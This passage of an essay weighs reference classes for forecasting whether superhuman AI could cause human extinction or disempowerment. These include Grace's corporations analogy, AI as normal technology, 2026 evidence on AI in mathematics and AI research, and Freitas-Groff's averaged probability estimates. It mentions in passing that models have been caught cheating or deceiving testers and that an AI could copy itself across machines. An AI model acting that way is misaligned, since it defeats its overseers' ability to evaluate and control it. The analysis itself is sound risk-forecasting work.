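Grace then replaces "superhuman AI systems" with "corporations" and checks whether the reasons still hold. The first step needs little change, because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable in companies as well as in machines. One of the original reasons, that training might produce goal-directed systems by accident, applies only to machine learning, but Grace doesn't consider it essential.

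The second step rests on the difficulty of finding a goal that is both useful and safe. One of Grace's examples is an AI system told to maximise a company's revenue, which might serve the company well until it was powerful enough to harm society openly. The example applies almost unchanged to an actual company. It is also hard to instil any particular goal in a corporation, as Chiang's complaint about Facebook and Amazon suggests. If nearly every goal that departs from human values would be disastrous when a powerful agent pursued it, then corporations' goals should be disastrous too.

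In the original third step, AI systems destroy humanity quickly or gradually gather power because they are more intelligent than people. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual, so by the same reasoning they should accumulate resources until humans no longer control the future, and will very likely ruin everything. Grace agrees that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but says people don't generally regard those problems as "existentially deadly". She concludes that the argument proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something false.

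Grace argues that if corporations satisfy the premises and the disaster doesn't follow, the premises don't establish disaster for AI either. This test doesn't require a base rate, but it doesn't show where the argument goes wrong. Imperfect goals may be less bad than step 2 implies, since corporations' goals overlap with human ones enough for many people to favour their existence. Or an agent opposed by millions of other people and organisations may be able to achieve less than step 3 implies. Grace illustrates both possibilities with AI systems that try to increase Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. In this scenario, people buy huge amounts and wonder whether it is too much, but killing everyone never looks like the best way to sell more.

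Grace anticipates three objections to the comparison. Corporations consist of humans, who can control them to some extent. They may also not be smart enough to destroy the world, or not coherent enough, meaning that they don't pursue one consistent set of aims across all their decisions. She replies that the original argument must then include these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. Superhuman AI might well differ from corporations in all three respects, but someone would have to show how smart and how coherent a system must be before it becomes deadly.

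Grace's definition of superhuman AI covers systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. A large corporation is a reasonable stand-in for such systems, at least on work it can divide among its staff. The comparison is weaker for a system as far beyond a corporation as a corporation is beyond one employee. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, and denies only that anyone has shown it to be overwhelmingly likely.

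### AI as a social technology

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans also compare AI with large institutions, but treat neither as an intelligent agent. Their article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) groups large AI models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that many others have gathered. The price of bread condenses what farmers know about the harvest and what shoppers are willing to pay, and a baker can act on it without meeting any of them. A welfare office condenses people's circumstances into boxes on a form. A large model does something similar with an enormous amount of human writing and pictures. Each summary leaves out a great deal, and people use it because the full information would overwhelm them.

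Someone who follows Kuipers will ask what a corporation is trying to do and how to make it behave responsibly. Those questions don't suit a market, which has no goals but can still do harm, as when a rise in the price of grain leaves poor families hungry. For a social technology like a market, it is more useful to ask who gains, who loses, and which rules and institutions would make it work better. On the view that AI is a social technology, its precedents are upheavals such as the spread of printing, which were often violent but did not involve a new agent taking control.

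The same thing can fit both descriptions. A tax office processes information about millions of people and can also pursue one evader for years. Developers can likewise take a model that summarises human writing, connect it to a browser and a bank account, and give it a goal. Farrell and his co-authors explain well where such a system's knowledge comes from, but Kuipers's questions about agents are still relevant to how it will pursue the goal.

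### Disagreement about harm and restraint

Grace and Stross could agree on every fact about how corporations make decisions and still disagree about AI. Both think that corporations seek power and pursue goals that differ from human ones. Grace believes that people and other organisations can keep the resulting problems under control, "for some definition" of control, so anyone who agrees with Grace will expect humanity to cope with one more kind of powerful agent. Stross believes that corporations have captured democratic institutions and that people now live on the corporations' terms, which would lead a reader to expect people to lose still more power as AI advances.

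The evidence on whether regulation can restrain corporations is mixed. Stross himself credits regulation with making cars much safer. In the 1950s seat belts weren't standard, and even in the 1970s cars lacked the crumple zones that absorb the force of a crash. But he also describes regulators who used to work for the industries they oversee, and laws that arrive too late. The European Union's rule on cookies, small files that websites use to track visitors, led to the familiar cookie notices only in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people.

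Runciman points out that even the most powerful companies have no army or currency, and that the US Treasury quickly stopped Facebook's plan for a currency called Libra. But Kuipers observes that companies like Exxon negotiate with sovereign states as equals and are more powerful than most of them. Examples like Libra show that governments can still defeat a company on a matter they care about, but not how often they do, or how often a company's influence keeps a matter off the agenda.

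Some of the disagreement arises because the writers consider different outcomes. Grace's argument is about existential catastrophe, and it is strong on extinction, since hardly anyone expects a company to kill everybody in pursuit of revenue. Kuipers and Stross are concerned with who is in charge, and the survival of eight billion people is little evidence about that. A reader could accept both views and find corporations reassuring about extinction but much less so about disempowerment.

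Kuipers asks whether humans still have the power to change the laws under which corporations exist. Seat belt laws suggest that they do, at least when the danger is visible and the remedy is cheap. But in Citizens United (2010), the US Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend their own money on influencing voters, which gives them more influence over which laws change.

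## The view that today's AI systems are the best guide

The companies most likely to build superhuman AI already sell AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large neural networks on text, images and practice problems, and apply what they learn from each model to the next. If they continue this way, they will build superhuman AI with similar methods and sell it to many of the same customers. Corporations share the commercial setting but run on human employees, and human dominance over gorillas shares none of these features.

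Today's systems are also easier to study. A researcher can give a model the same task a thousand times, change one word and compare the results, but nobody can rerun human history or a corporation's history this way. Economists can survey the firms that use AI, and others count the incidents in which it has done harm. Researchers can also catch models cheating or deceiving their testers, though that does not settle whether much stronger models would do the same.

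The weakness of the comparison is that frontier AI is not yet superhuman, so forecasters have to extrapolate from its record. One way is to assume that AI will spread through society as earlier technologies did.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that its large effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They offer this view as a description of AI now, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They explicitly reject treating AI like a separate species.

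Their forecast of decades comes from dividing progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, which make AI capable of more tasks. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or business decides to use a product, and society changes a great deal only after many have adopted it and reorganised their work around it. Narayanan illustrates the stages with coding in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same argument. Language models are the method, and an editor that writes code is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. The final stage, adaptation, could bring extreme personalisation, perhaps software written for a single user.

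Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can release a better model within months, but a hospital that wants to use it must check that it works on its own patients, connect it to their records, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that used it have good reason to adopt the next tool slowly.

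Electricity took a similar course. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026 (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of change. They object to two camps. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, a belief they find among the heads of AI companies and, to their surprise, some of the industry's strongest critics. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology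 to fit around them.

They illustrate the difference with medicine. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but each drug must then go through clinical trials that take years. The first camp tends to forget the trials. The second tends to point to them and go no further, whereas Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could become quicker, for instance by doing some of the testing on computers.

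This makes their position more flexible than the 2025 essay's forecast of decades, but also harder to test. If institutions can reform themselves, and AI can help, then the speed limits can change, and a forecaster cannot simply infer them from the history of electricity. The argument also depends on AI spreading because people choose to use it. Products spread that way, but a computer virus spreads without anybody deciding to adopt it, and an AI system that copied itself onto other people's machines would not need hospitals' approval to spread.

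### Capability and effect in late 2026

If AI is a normal technology, its capabilities should be well ahead of its effects, and in 2026 they were. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which an AI model is given a published paper's code and data and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. The length of tasks AI can complete has grown even faster. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By June 2026 the figure was at least 16 hours, and METR, the non-profit that measures it, was running out of tasks long enough for the test.

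Businesses have moved more slowly. A quarter of U.S. firms use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. These figures include both a florist who asks a chatbot for a slogan and a bank that has rebuilt its back office. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

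Profits have changed even less. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that this share had stopped growing. McKinsey surveys a different set of companies from the Census Bureau, so the two percentages don't imply that more businesses profit from AI than use it.

AI's effect on the whole economy is small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate how much the boom in data centres has changed the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to American GDP. The building boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying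 rise in share prices. Both figures measure the effect of building and financing AI, so they would be much the same if the data centres stood idle, as long as investors remained enthusiastic.

Productivity is the better test of whether AI is useful, and Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". In July he had estimated that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to American labour productivity since 2019, as 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Productivity grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year over that time, or roughly 14 percent altogether, so AI would account for about a thirtieth of the growth.

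Furman is nevertheless optimistic. He thinks most firms have barely started using AI, some have lost productivity because they are paying people to work out what to do with it, and perhaps a tenth already see marked gains. As the rest catch up, he expects productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.5, but not the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

All this fits both the normal technology view and a future in which the effects start slowly and then accelerate. Carollo and colleagues think that most of the transition probably still lies ahead, and ChatGPT had been public for only three and a half years when they did their analysis. Four years after the first power stations opened, economists could have learned very little about electricity from the economic data.

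### Mathematics as a sample

In one field, mathematics, AI has passed the best humans at a central part of the work. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI began training a new model. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by September 21 it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The pace surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians. On October 6 the company published a much larger batch of results with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

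In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) counts 372 results in the October batch. One was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximate answer is very hard to compute. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the new proof so badly written that she could follow it only with an AI model's help, and she called its central construction "alien craziness".

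On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, after months of guiding the company's model Claude (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The proof had no readable paper, only 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had reached 265 pages by November 22, with thirteen steps still taken on trust.

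So far this looks like a small example of the gap between invention and effect. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he is confident that some uses will follow once people understand the ideas. Hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs when he wrote, and human understanding is the kind of bottleneck that Kapoor and colleagues have in mind.

Another bottleneck in mathematics, however, eased within months. Translating an ordinary proof into code that a computer can check used to be slow work for specialists. In May 2026 researchers at Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks with AI, but the result was full of errors. In September AI agents at Anthropic translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A forecast made in May that checking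 would hold AI mathematics back for years would have been wrong by the autumn.

Conferences have had to adapt as well. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years. For 2027 its committee feared it would receive many papers by people who had used AI to solve a problem without understanding it. STOC's new policies limit each author to five submissions, make authors' names and papers public, and require a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Under the formal call for papers, every listed author must be human and the video should last 20 to 30 minutes. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without the new rules, and the public list has 1,665.

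The video shows that the committee now expects a human author to be able to explain the proof, but not necessarily to have found it. Kapoor and colleagues could point to STOC as an institution that reformed itself quickly and kept its purpose, and the committee calls the rules experiments. But the committee was reacting to a change that had already happened, and submissions doubled anyway.

Mathematics therefore gives some evidence about the speed of the change. AI can overtake the best people in a field within months, and even its makers may be surprised. Mathematics also offers a mild example of dependence, since Moshkovitz needed one AI system to explain what another had written. If the same happened in law or military planning, people might formally approve decisions they could no longer understand.

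The October episode in mathematics is a poor sample of the dangers. A theorem gives its author no land, money or weapons, so it is hardly reassuring that nobody lost control of anything. Mathematics also has a safeguard that most work lacks. Lean can verify a proof even if nobody trusts or understands its author, but no program can certify a business plan or a peace treaty in the same way. The mathematicians were also not outclassed at everything. People still chose what to publish, and OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians and physicists about how to do it. Superhuman AI would be better than people at much of the advising and checking they relied on this time.

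Success in mathematics also doesn't show that AI will soon surpass people in other fields. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. They had AI agents attempt open-ended research on AI, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

### AI's share of AI research

The rejected papers matter because a technology that improves itself would break the pattern of earlier ones such as electric motors, which did not design their own successors. The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as past technologies. The objection is logically sound, because a slow start can precede either continued slow change or runaway growth. To choose between these, a forecaster needs evidence on whether AI is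 speeding up its own development.

Anthropic compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is closer to open-ended research than reproducing a published paper is, but it is easier than choosing a question worth months of work. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

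A month later, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

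The reports from the two companies conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic estimated how much of the work AI leads and Google DeepMind measured how fast the work advances. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, that AI takes over 26 of them and finishes its part instantly, and that people do the rest at their old speed. The project still takes 74 days, which makes it only about 1.35 times as fast. In general, if AI takes over a share *s* of the time, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *s*):

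| Share of the time AI takes over | Days left out of 100 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 74 | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

This calculation is rough, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, and experiments take computer time however clever the researcher is. But it shows how AI could do a large and growing part of the research for some time without much visible acceleration, and how progress could then speed up quickly. It also shows why Kapoor and colleagues attach so much weight to open-ended work. If people still have to do even a tenth of the job because AI is bad at it, progress can't become more than ten times faster.

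AI companies also face fewer of the delays that slow the adoption of AI elsewhere. A drug company must wait for trials and a hospital must protect its patients, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without needing customers or a product. Capabilities could therefore grow very fast inside a few companies while surveys of florists and banks still showed modest change. A dangerous system could exist in a laboratory before most businesses had found a use for earlier models, so the economic figures are better evidence about jobs and growth than about disempowerment.

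## The view that many comparisons should be averaged, with the estimates worked through

A forecaster who learns something from human dominance, corporations and today's AI can turn each comparison into a number, give more weight to those that fit better, and average them. Freitas-Groff did this in 2023, and to his knowledge nobody had tried it for superhuman AI before. He thinks reference class tennis is less of a problem than its critics suppose, because some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them at least lets readers see which ones someone must rely on to reach a high or low probability. He calls the work rough and invites readers to copy his spreadsheet and change the weights.

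### Six classes and two outcomes

Freitas-Groff estimates the probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction and, separately, the share of humanity's resources that it will control. He uses six reference classes:

| Reference class | Evidence on extinction | Evidence on control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species lost | Share of land and living matter taken over |
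| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, germ warfare, nuclear war and others | None |
| Governments and corporations | None | Shares of spending, jobs and assets |
| Past inventions | How often a threatening invention ended humanity | How often a major invention transformed society |
| Today's AI | Deaths in recorded incidents | Share of work that machines could take over |
| Consumer products | Recalls and deaths from defects | None |

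He gives the species class the most weight, known extinction threats the next most, and the others far less. For extinction, weights of 15 for species, 10 for known threats, 2 for product defects and 1 for AI incidents reproduce his published averages. His tables also have rows for past inventions, but those averages don't include them.

Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets a prior for human extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 percent. For AI's control of human resources, he gets between 5 and 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. He concludes that people can worry about AI without multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes, but that most reference classes don't support a probability of extinction above one half.

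### The species estimate

The calculation starts from Barnosky's finding that half of all large mammal species died out as humans spread. If superhuman AI is to people what people were to those mammals, the prior for human extinction is 50 percent. But other intelligent animals have appeared without wiping anything out. There are eight living species of great ape: humans, two kinds of chimpanzee, two of gorilla and three of orangutan. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have caused no extinctions, so the average great ape has eliminated 50/8 = 6.25 percent of large mammal species. Averaging over all 450 or so primate species gives 50/450 = 0.11 percent. He does the same with two broader counts of mammals:

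| Share of species lost | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mammals, after humans arrived | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, after humans arrived | 34.1% | 4.26% | 0.076% |
| All mammals, projected over 100 years | 15.9% | 1.99% | 0.035% |

The estimate varies about threefold down the table and 450-fold across it. Fossil evidence can't settle which column to use, because the columns differ only in what humans are supposed to be an example of. If intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, the first column is right. The last column treats superhuman AI as a primate drawn at random, which is hard to defend for a system that is by definition more capable than people. Dividing by eight is easier to accept as a rough discount, since only one species has ever dominated the rest. Freitas-Groff admits that the adjustment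 could be in the wrong direction, because that species is also the most intelligent.

He adds some rows for invasive species, which needn't be cleverer than the natives but have abilities the natives have never faced. Each predatory mammal that people brought to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals didn't raise it. With all the rows included, the weighted mean for the class is 8.9 percent.

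That figure has no time limit, but the forecast covers only fifty years, and humans took tens of thousands of years to kill off the large mammals. Freitas-Groff uses two clocks to convert the figure to a fifty-year estimate. On the biological clock, AI does damage only as fast as a new species would. A new species does almost no damage in fifty years, so all the rows based on humans fall to zero.

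On the computational clock, the damage depends on how much thinking has been done. Freitas-Groff uses the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates of how many computations a human performs to work out how many humanity performed during the large-mammal extinctions. Using her forecasts, he puts the chance that AI will match that total within ten years of becoming superhuman at 24.7 percent, so the 50 percent in the table becomes 0.247 × 50 = 12.4 percent over ten years. He treats a match within fifty years as certain, so the fifty-year figure stays at 50 percent. Finally, he takes a weighted average across the clocks. His fifty-year mean for extinction is 6.69 percent, three quarters of the figure without a time limit, which corresponds to a weight of about three quarters on the computational clock.

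Using the computational clock means assuming that killing speeds up in proportion to thinking. But hunters had to walk to the mammoths, and an AI would have to wait for factories to be built and machines to be delivered, however quickly it planned them. Freitas-Groff keeps the biological clock partly for this reason, since persuading or killing large numbers of people may take time. He also finds a hint in the extinction record that speed makes newcomers more dangerous. In Australia and the Americas, where humans arrived suddenly, 62 to 80 percent of large mammals died out, compared with 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia, where humans had evolved alongside the animals.

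### The organisations estimate

For governments and corporations, Freitas-Groff asks what share of the world's resources organised groups already control. He uses seven figures:

| What he counts | Share |
|---|---|
| US government spending, as a share of GDP | 43.7% |
| US central government spending, as a share of GDP | 33.0% |
| People who are citizens of a state | 99.9% |
| Workers employed by governments in rich countries | 17.9% |
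| Corporate assets, as a share of global assets | 53.6% |
| Government assets, as a share of global assets | 9.4% |
| A second row labelled corporate assets | 63.0% |

The plain average of the seven probabilities is 46 percent. Freitas-Groff also averages them using the geometric mean of odds. This method first converts each probability to odds by dividing it by the probability that the event doesn't happen, so 43.7 percent becomes 43.7/56.3, or 0.78. The product of all seven odds is about 17, and the seventh root of 17 is 1.5. Odds of 1.5 correspond to a probability of 1.5/(1 + 1.5), or 60 percent.

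Citizenship accounts for much of this. Its odds are 999 to 1, while none of the other six figures has odds above 1.7 to 1. Without it, the plain average drops to 37 percent and the geometric mean of odds to 34 percent. If governments granted citizenship to most stateless people, leaving only one person in 10,000 stateless, the geometric mean of odds would rise from 60 to 68 percent, although no resources would have changed hands.

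Citizenship also doesn't measure control very well. A state can tax its citizens and send them to war, but citizenship also gives people claims against the state, such as a passport, a vote and the right to come home. Stateless people are still subject to governments, since a border guard can detain them, and often no consulate will help. The 99.9 percent shows that states have divided nearly all of humanity between them, but it doesn't measure anyone's share of resources.

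The last row looks like a mistake. Its 63.0 percent is exactly the sum of corporate assets (53.6 percent) and government assets (9.4 percent), so it seems to combine two rows already in the table. Without this row and the citizenship row, the plain average is 32 percent and the geometric mean of odds gives 28 percent.

Even the five remaining figures need care, because it is hard to separate what a group controls from what its members control. A US government pension counts as government spending, but the pensioner decides what to buy with it. Corporations own factories, and shareholders own the corporations. Freitas-Groff acknowledges this difficulty and adds that people hand resources to governments and companies more willingly than they might to an AI. He again applies his two clocks, weighting them equally. With his own weights on the rows, this lowers the estimate for the class to 20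 percent by the plain average and 29 percent by the geometric mean of odds.

### Inventions, known threats and faulty products

No invention has killed everyone so far, so the observed rate of extinction is zero, but surviving ten inventions doesn't show that the eleventh is perfectly safe. Freitas-Groff therefore uses Bayesian statistics and treats the true rate as unknown. He starts from the probability distribution Beta(0.5, 0.5), which has the same effect as having already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After *k* extinctions among *n* threatening inventions, the expected rate is (0.5 + *k*)/(1 + *n*). With no extinctions this becomes 1/(2*n* + 2), and for *n* = 10 it is 1/22, or 4.5 percent.

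For his ten-year estimate, he counts ten categories of threatening invention. If he counts the inventions individually, there are about ninety and the estimate falls to 0.5 percent. Both counts depend on his judgment of which inventions would have looked threatening at the time. The estimate also depends on the starting distribution. A flat one, Beta(1, 1), is just as conventional and gives 1/(*n* + 2), or 8.3 percent for ten categories. Before any evidence, both distributions put the expected chance of extinction at one half, and ten survivals can lower it only by a limited amount.

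He also calculates how high the rate could be before humanity's survival would have been very unlikely. If each of ten inventions had a 37 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would be only 1 percent, since 0.63 to the tenth power is about 0.01. The record is thus evidence against very high rates, but it can't be used to distinguish 4 percent from 0.04 percent. Freitas-Groff thinks the 4.5 percent estimate should perhaps be treated as an upper bound, because it ignores everything else people know, including that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years.

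For known extinction threats, Freitas-Groff uses estimates with more evidence behind them. One extrapolates from the death tolls of past biological attacks, and others are based on the frequency of large asteroids or nearby exploding stars. The mean probability is about 0.005 percent over fifty years. He expects this to be too low for AI, which, unlike an asteroid, might seek out survivors. It could also be too high, since scientists have established that an asteroid could end humanity, while the claim that AI could do so rests mostly on argument.

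Product defects are the least natural of the classes. In the US, 58.5 percent of car models are recalled within fifty years, but he puts the chance of dying from recalled meat at about 2 in 10 billion. The car figure might be relevant if any serious defect in superhuman AI would be catastrophic. But it also reflects how strict regulators are. Recalls have become more common as society has come to care more about safety, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that cars have become more dangerous.

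### AI incidents as a base rate

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI. When Freitas-Groff used it, it contained at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and fewer than ten on a more reasonable count. He estimated the risk of extinction by multiplying how often AI causes a critical incident by the chance that such an incident kills eight billion people. To estimate that chance, he had to fit a curve to the death tolls and extend it far beyond the largest of them.

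Freitas-Groff tried three families of curve. The normal distribution makes very large disasters practically impossible, and gave zero every time. The lognormal allows somewhat larger ones and gave almost zero. The Pareto distribution, often used for wars and earthquakes, gave estimates of up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a test of fit to the data. The results also contradicted one another, because the risk from AI in a single year came out higher than the risk from all AI companies since 1982. He calls this a fluke of the fitting and considers the class uninformative about extinction.

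A single incident can change such an estimate greatly, as an invented example shows. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that a fatal incident kills more than *x* people is (*m*/*x*)^*α*, where *m* is the smallest possible death toll and *α* determines how quickly the chance falls as *x* grows. The standard estimate of *α* is the number of incidents divided by the sum of ln(death toll/*m*) over all of them. If *m* is 1 and nine incidents have killed two people each, *α* is 1.44, and the chance that the next fatal incident kills more than eight billion is about 5 in a million billion. Adding a tenth incident with 160 deaths lowers *α* to 0.88 and raises the chance to about 2 in a billion, which is more than 300,000 times higher.

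Such an incident may already have happened. In May 2026 the OECD's incident monitor listed an error by an AI-enabled target recognition system that had reportedly led to more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran. Anyone who repeated Freitas-Groff's fit today would have to decide whether to include this incident and how much of the blame to assign to the AI.

The formula for inventions doesn't use curves and is easy to apply to new data. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026. None of these incidents ended humanity, so with *n* = 1,618 the expected chance of extinction per incident is 1/3,238, or 0.031 percent. The OECD (2025) had listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards by September 2026, which would give 0.003 percent. Its list includes events that harmed nobody, such as an experiment where AI agents in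 a simulation developed their own shorthand. The estimates therefore differ tenfold because the two projects count different things, not because of how dangerous AI is.

Even a single database is a poor measure of how often AI causes harm. Booth (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, so its size depends on what journalists cover and volunteers submit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. AI may have done more harm in 2025, but people also used it more and reporters gave it more attention. Atherton warns against treating clusters in the database as frequencies. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, he searched the local press for earlier cases, and the database soon had a cluster of incidents from Kosovo.

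The incidents also aren't comparable with one another. In Incident 1477, a scammer used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get a couple in Florida to pay a vet's fee. Incident 1492 was a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI targeting system. The formula counts each as one more occasion on which humanity could have died out but didn't, so more incidents of either kind would make AI look safer.

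The 0.031 percent also becomes alarming when the forecast covers a year instead of one incident. If there are another 362 incidents next year, the same model gives a chance of nearly 10 percent that at least one of them causes human extinction. Almost all of that comes from the half an extinction built into the starting distribution. A better base rate would count only incidents in which an AI had both a way to kill very large numbers of people and some tendency to use it, and there may not have been any yet.

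### Two averages, a hundredfold difference

These are the fifty-year estimates for extinction, with the weights that reproduce Freitas-Groff's totals:

| Reference class | Weight | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | 15 | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | 10 | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Product defects | 2 | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| AI incidents | 1 | 0.07% | 0.14% |
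| All four together | 28 | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The choice of average alone changes the answer more than a hundredfold, from about 1 in 27 with the arithmetic mean to about 1 in 3,100 with the geometric mean of odds. Species contribute 3.58 of the 3.75 percentage points in the arithmetic mean, and the estimates for known threats could be a thousand times smaller without visibly changing it. Removing the known threats would raise the result from the geometric mean of odds twelvefold, to 0.39 percent.

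Very small numbers have even more influence within a class. Among the known threats, Freitas-Groff lists a collapse of the vacuum of space, which would destroy everything, with a yearly probability of 1 in 10^660. An equally weighted geometric mean of the table's sixteen yearly estimates would be below 1 in 10^40 if it included this one unchanged, however high the others were. His published mean is about 7 in 100 million, so the entry can't have counted in full. A single zero would make the whole mean zero. Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next smallest value in the list, which is sensible but gives that value a lot of influence.

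The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Suppose one expert gives an event a 10 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 percent. The geometric mean of the odds, 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, is about 1 to 30, or 3.2 percent. If one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, 5.5 percent is correct, because each expert's figure is equally likely to be the true one.

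The post also shows that averaging odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Suppose three experts forecast a race that A, B or C must win. Each gives a different runner 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. The geometric mean of odds gives every runner 32.5 percent, or 97.5 percent in total. One reader proposed scaling the results up to 100 percent. The post's author objected that A's chances would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C.

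Other readers replied that the better method is whichever one forecasts better. One reported that averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, far outperformed averaging probabilities in the cases they cared about, and cited the forecasting site Metaculus. Another described ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, nine of whom say 1 in 100 million and one of whom says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets a bargain.

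The lottery example works because everyone knows roughly how lotteries work and can see that the tenth person is confused. Similarly, the people on forecasting sites answer the same question with overlapping information. Reference classes are different, since asteroid statistics contain no information about whether AI resembles an asteroid or a rival species. If the weights express how likely each class is to be the right guide, the arithmetic mean follows from ordinary probability theory, and 3.75 percent is a better summary of Freitas-Groff's assumptions than 0.032 percent. But this average is much less of a compromise between many comparisons than it appears, because it is essentially the species estimate multiplied by 15/28. Someone who gives that class a weight of one tenth instead will get an answer below 1 percent unless one of the other classes makes up the difference.

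### Why expected control exceeds the risk of extinction

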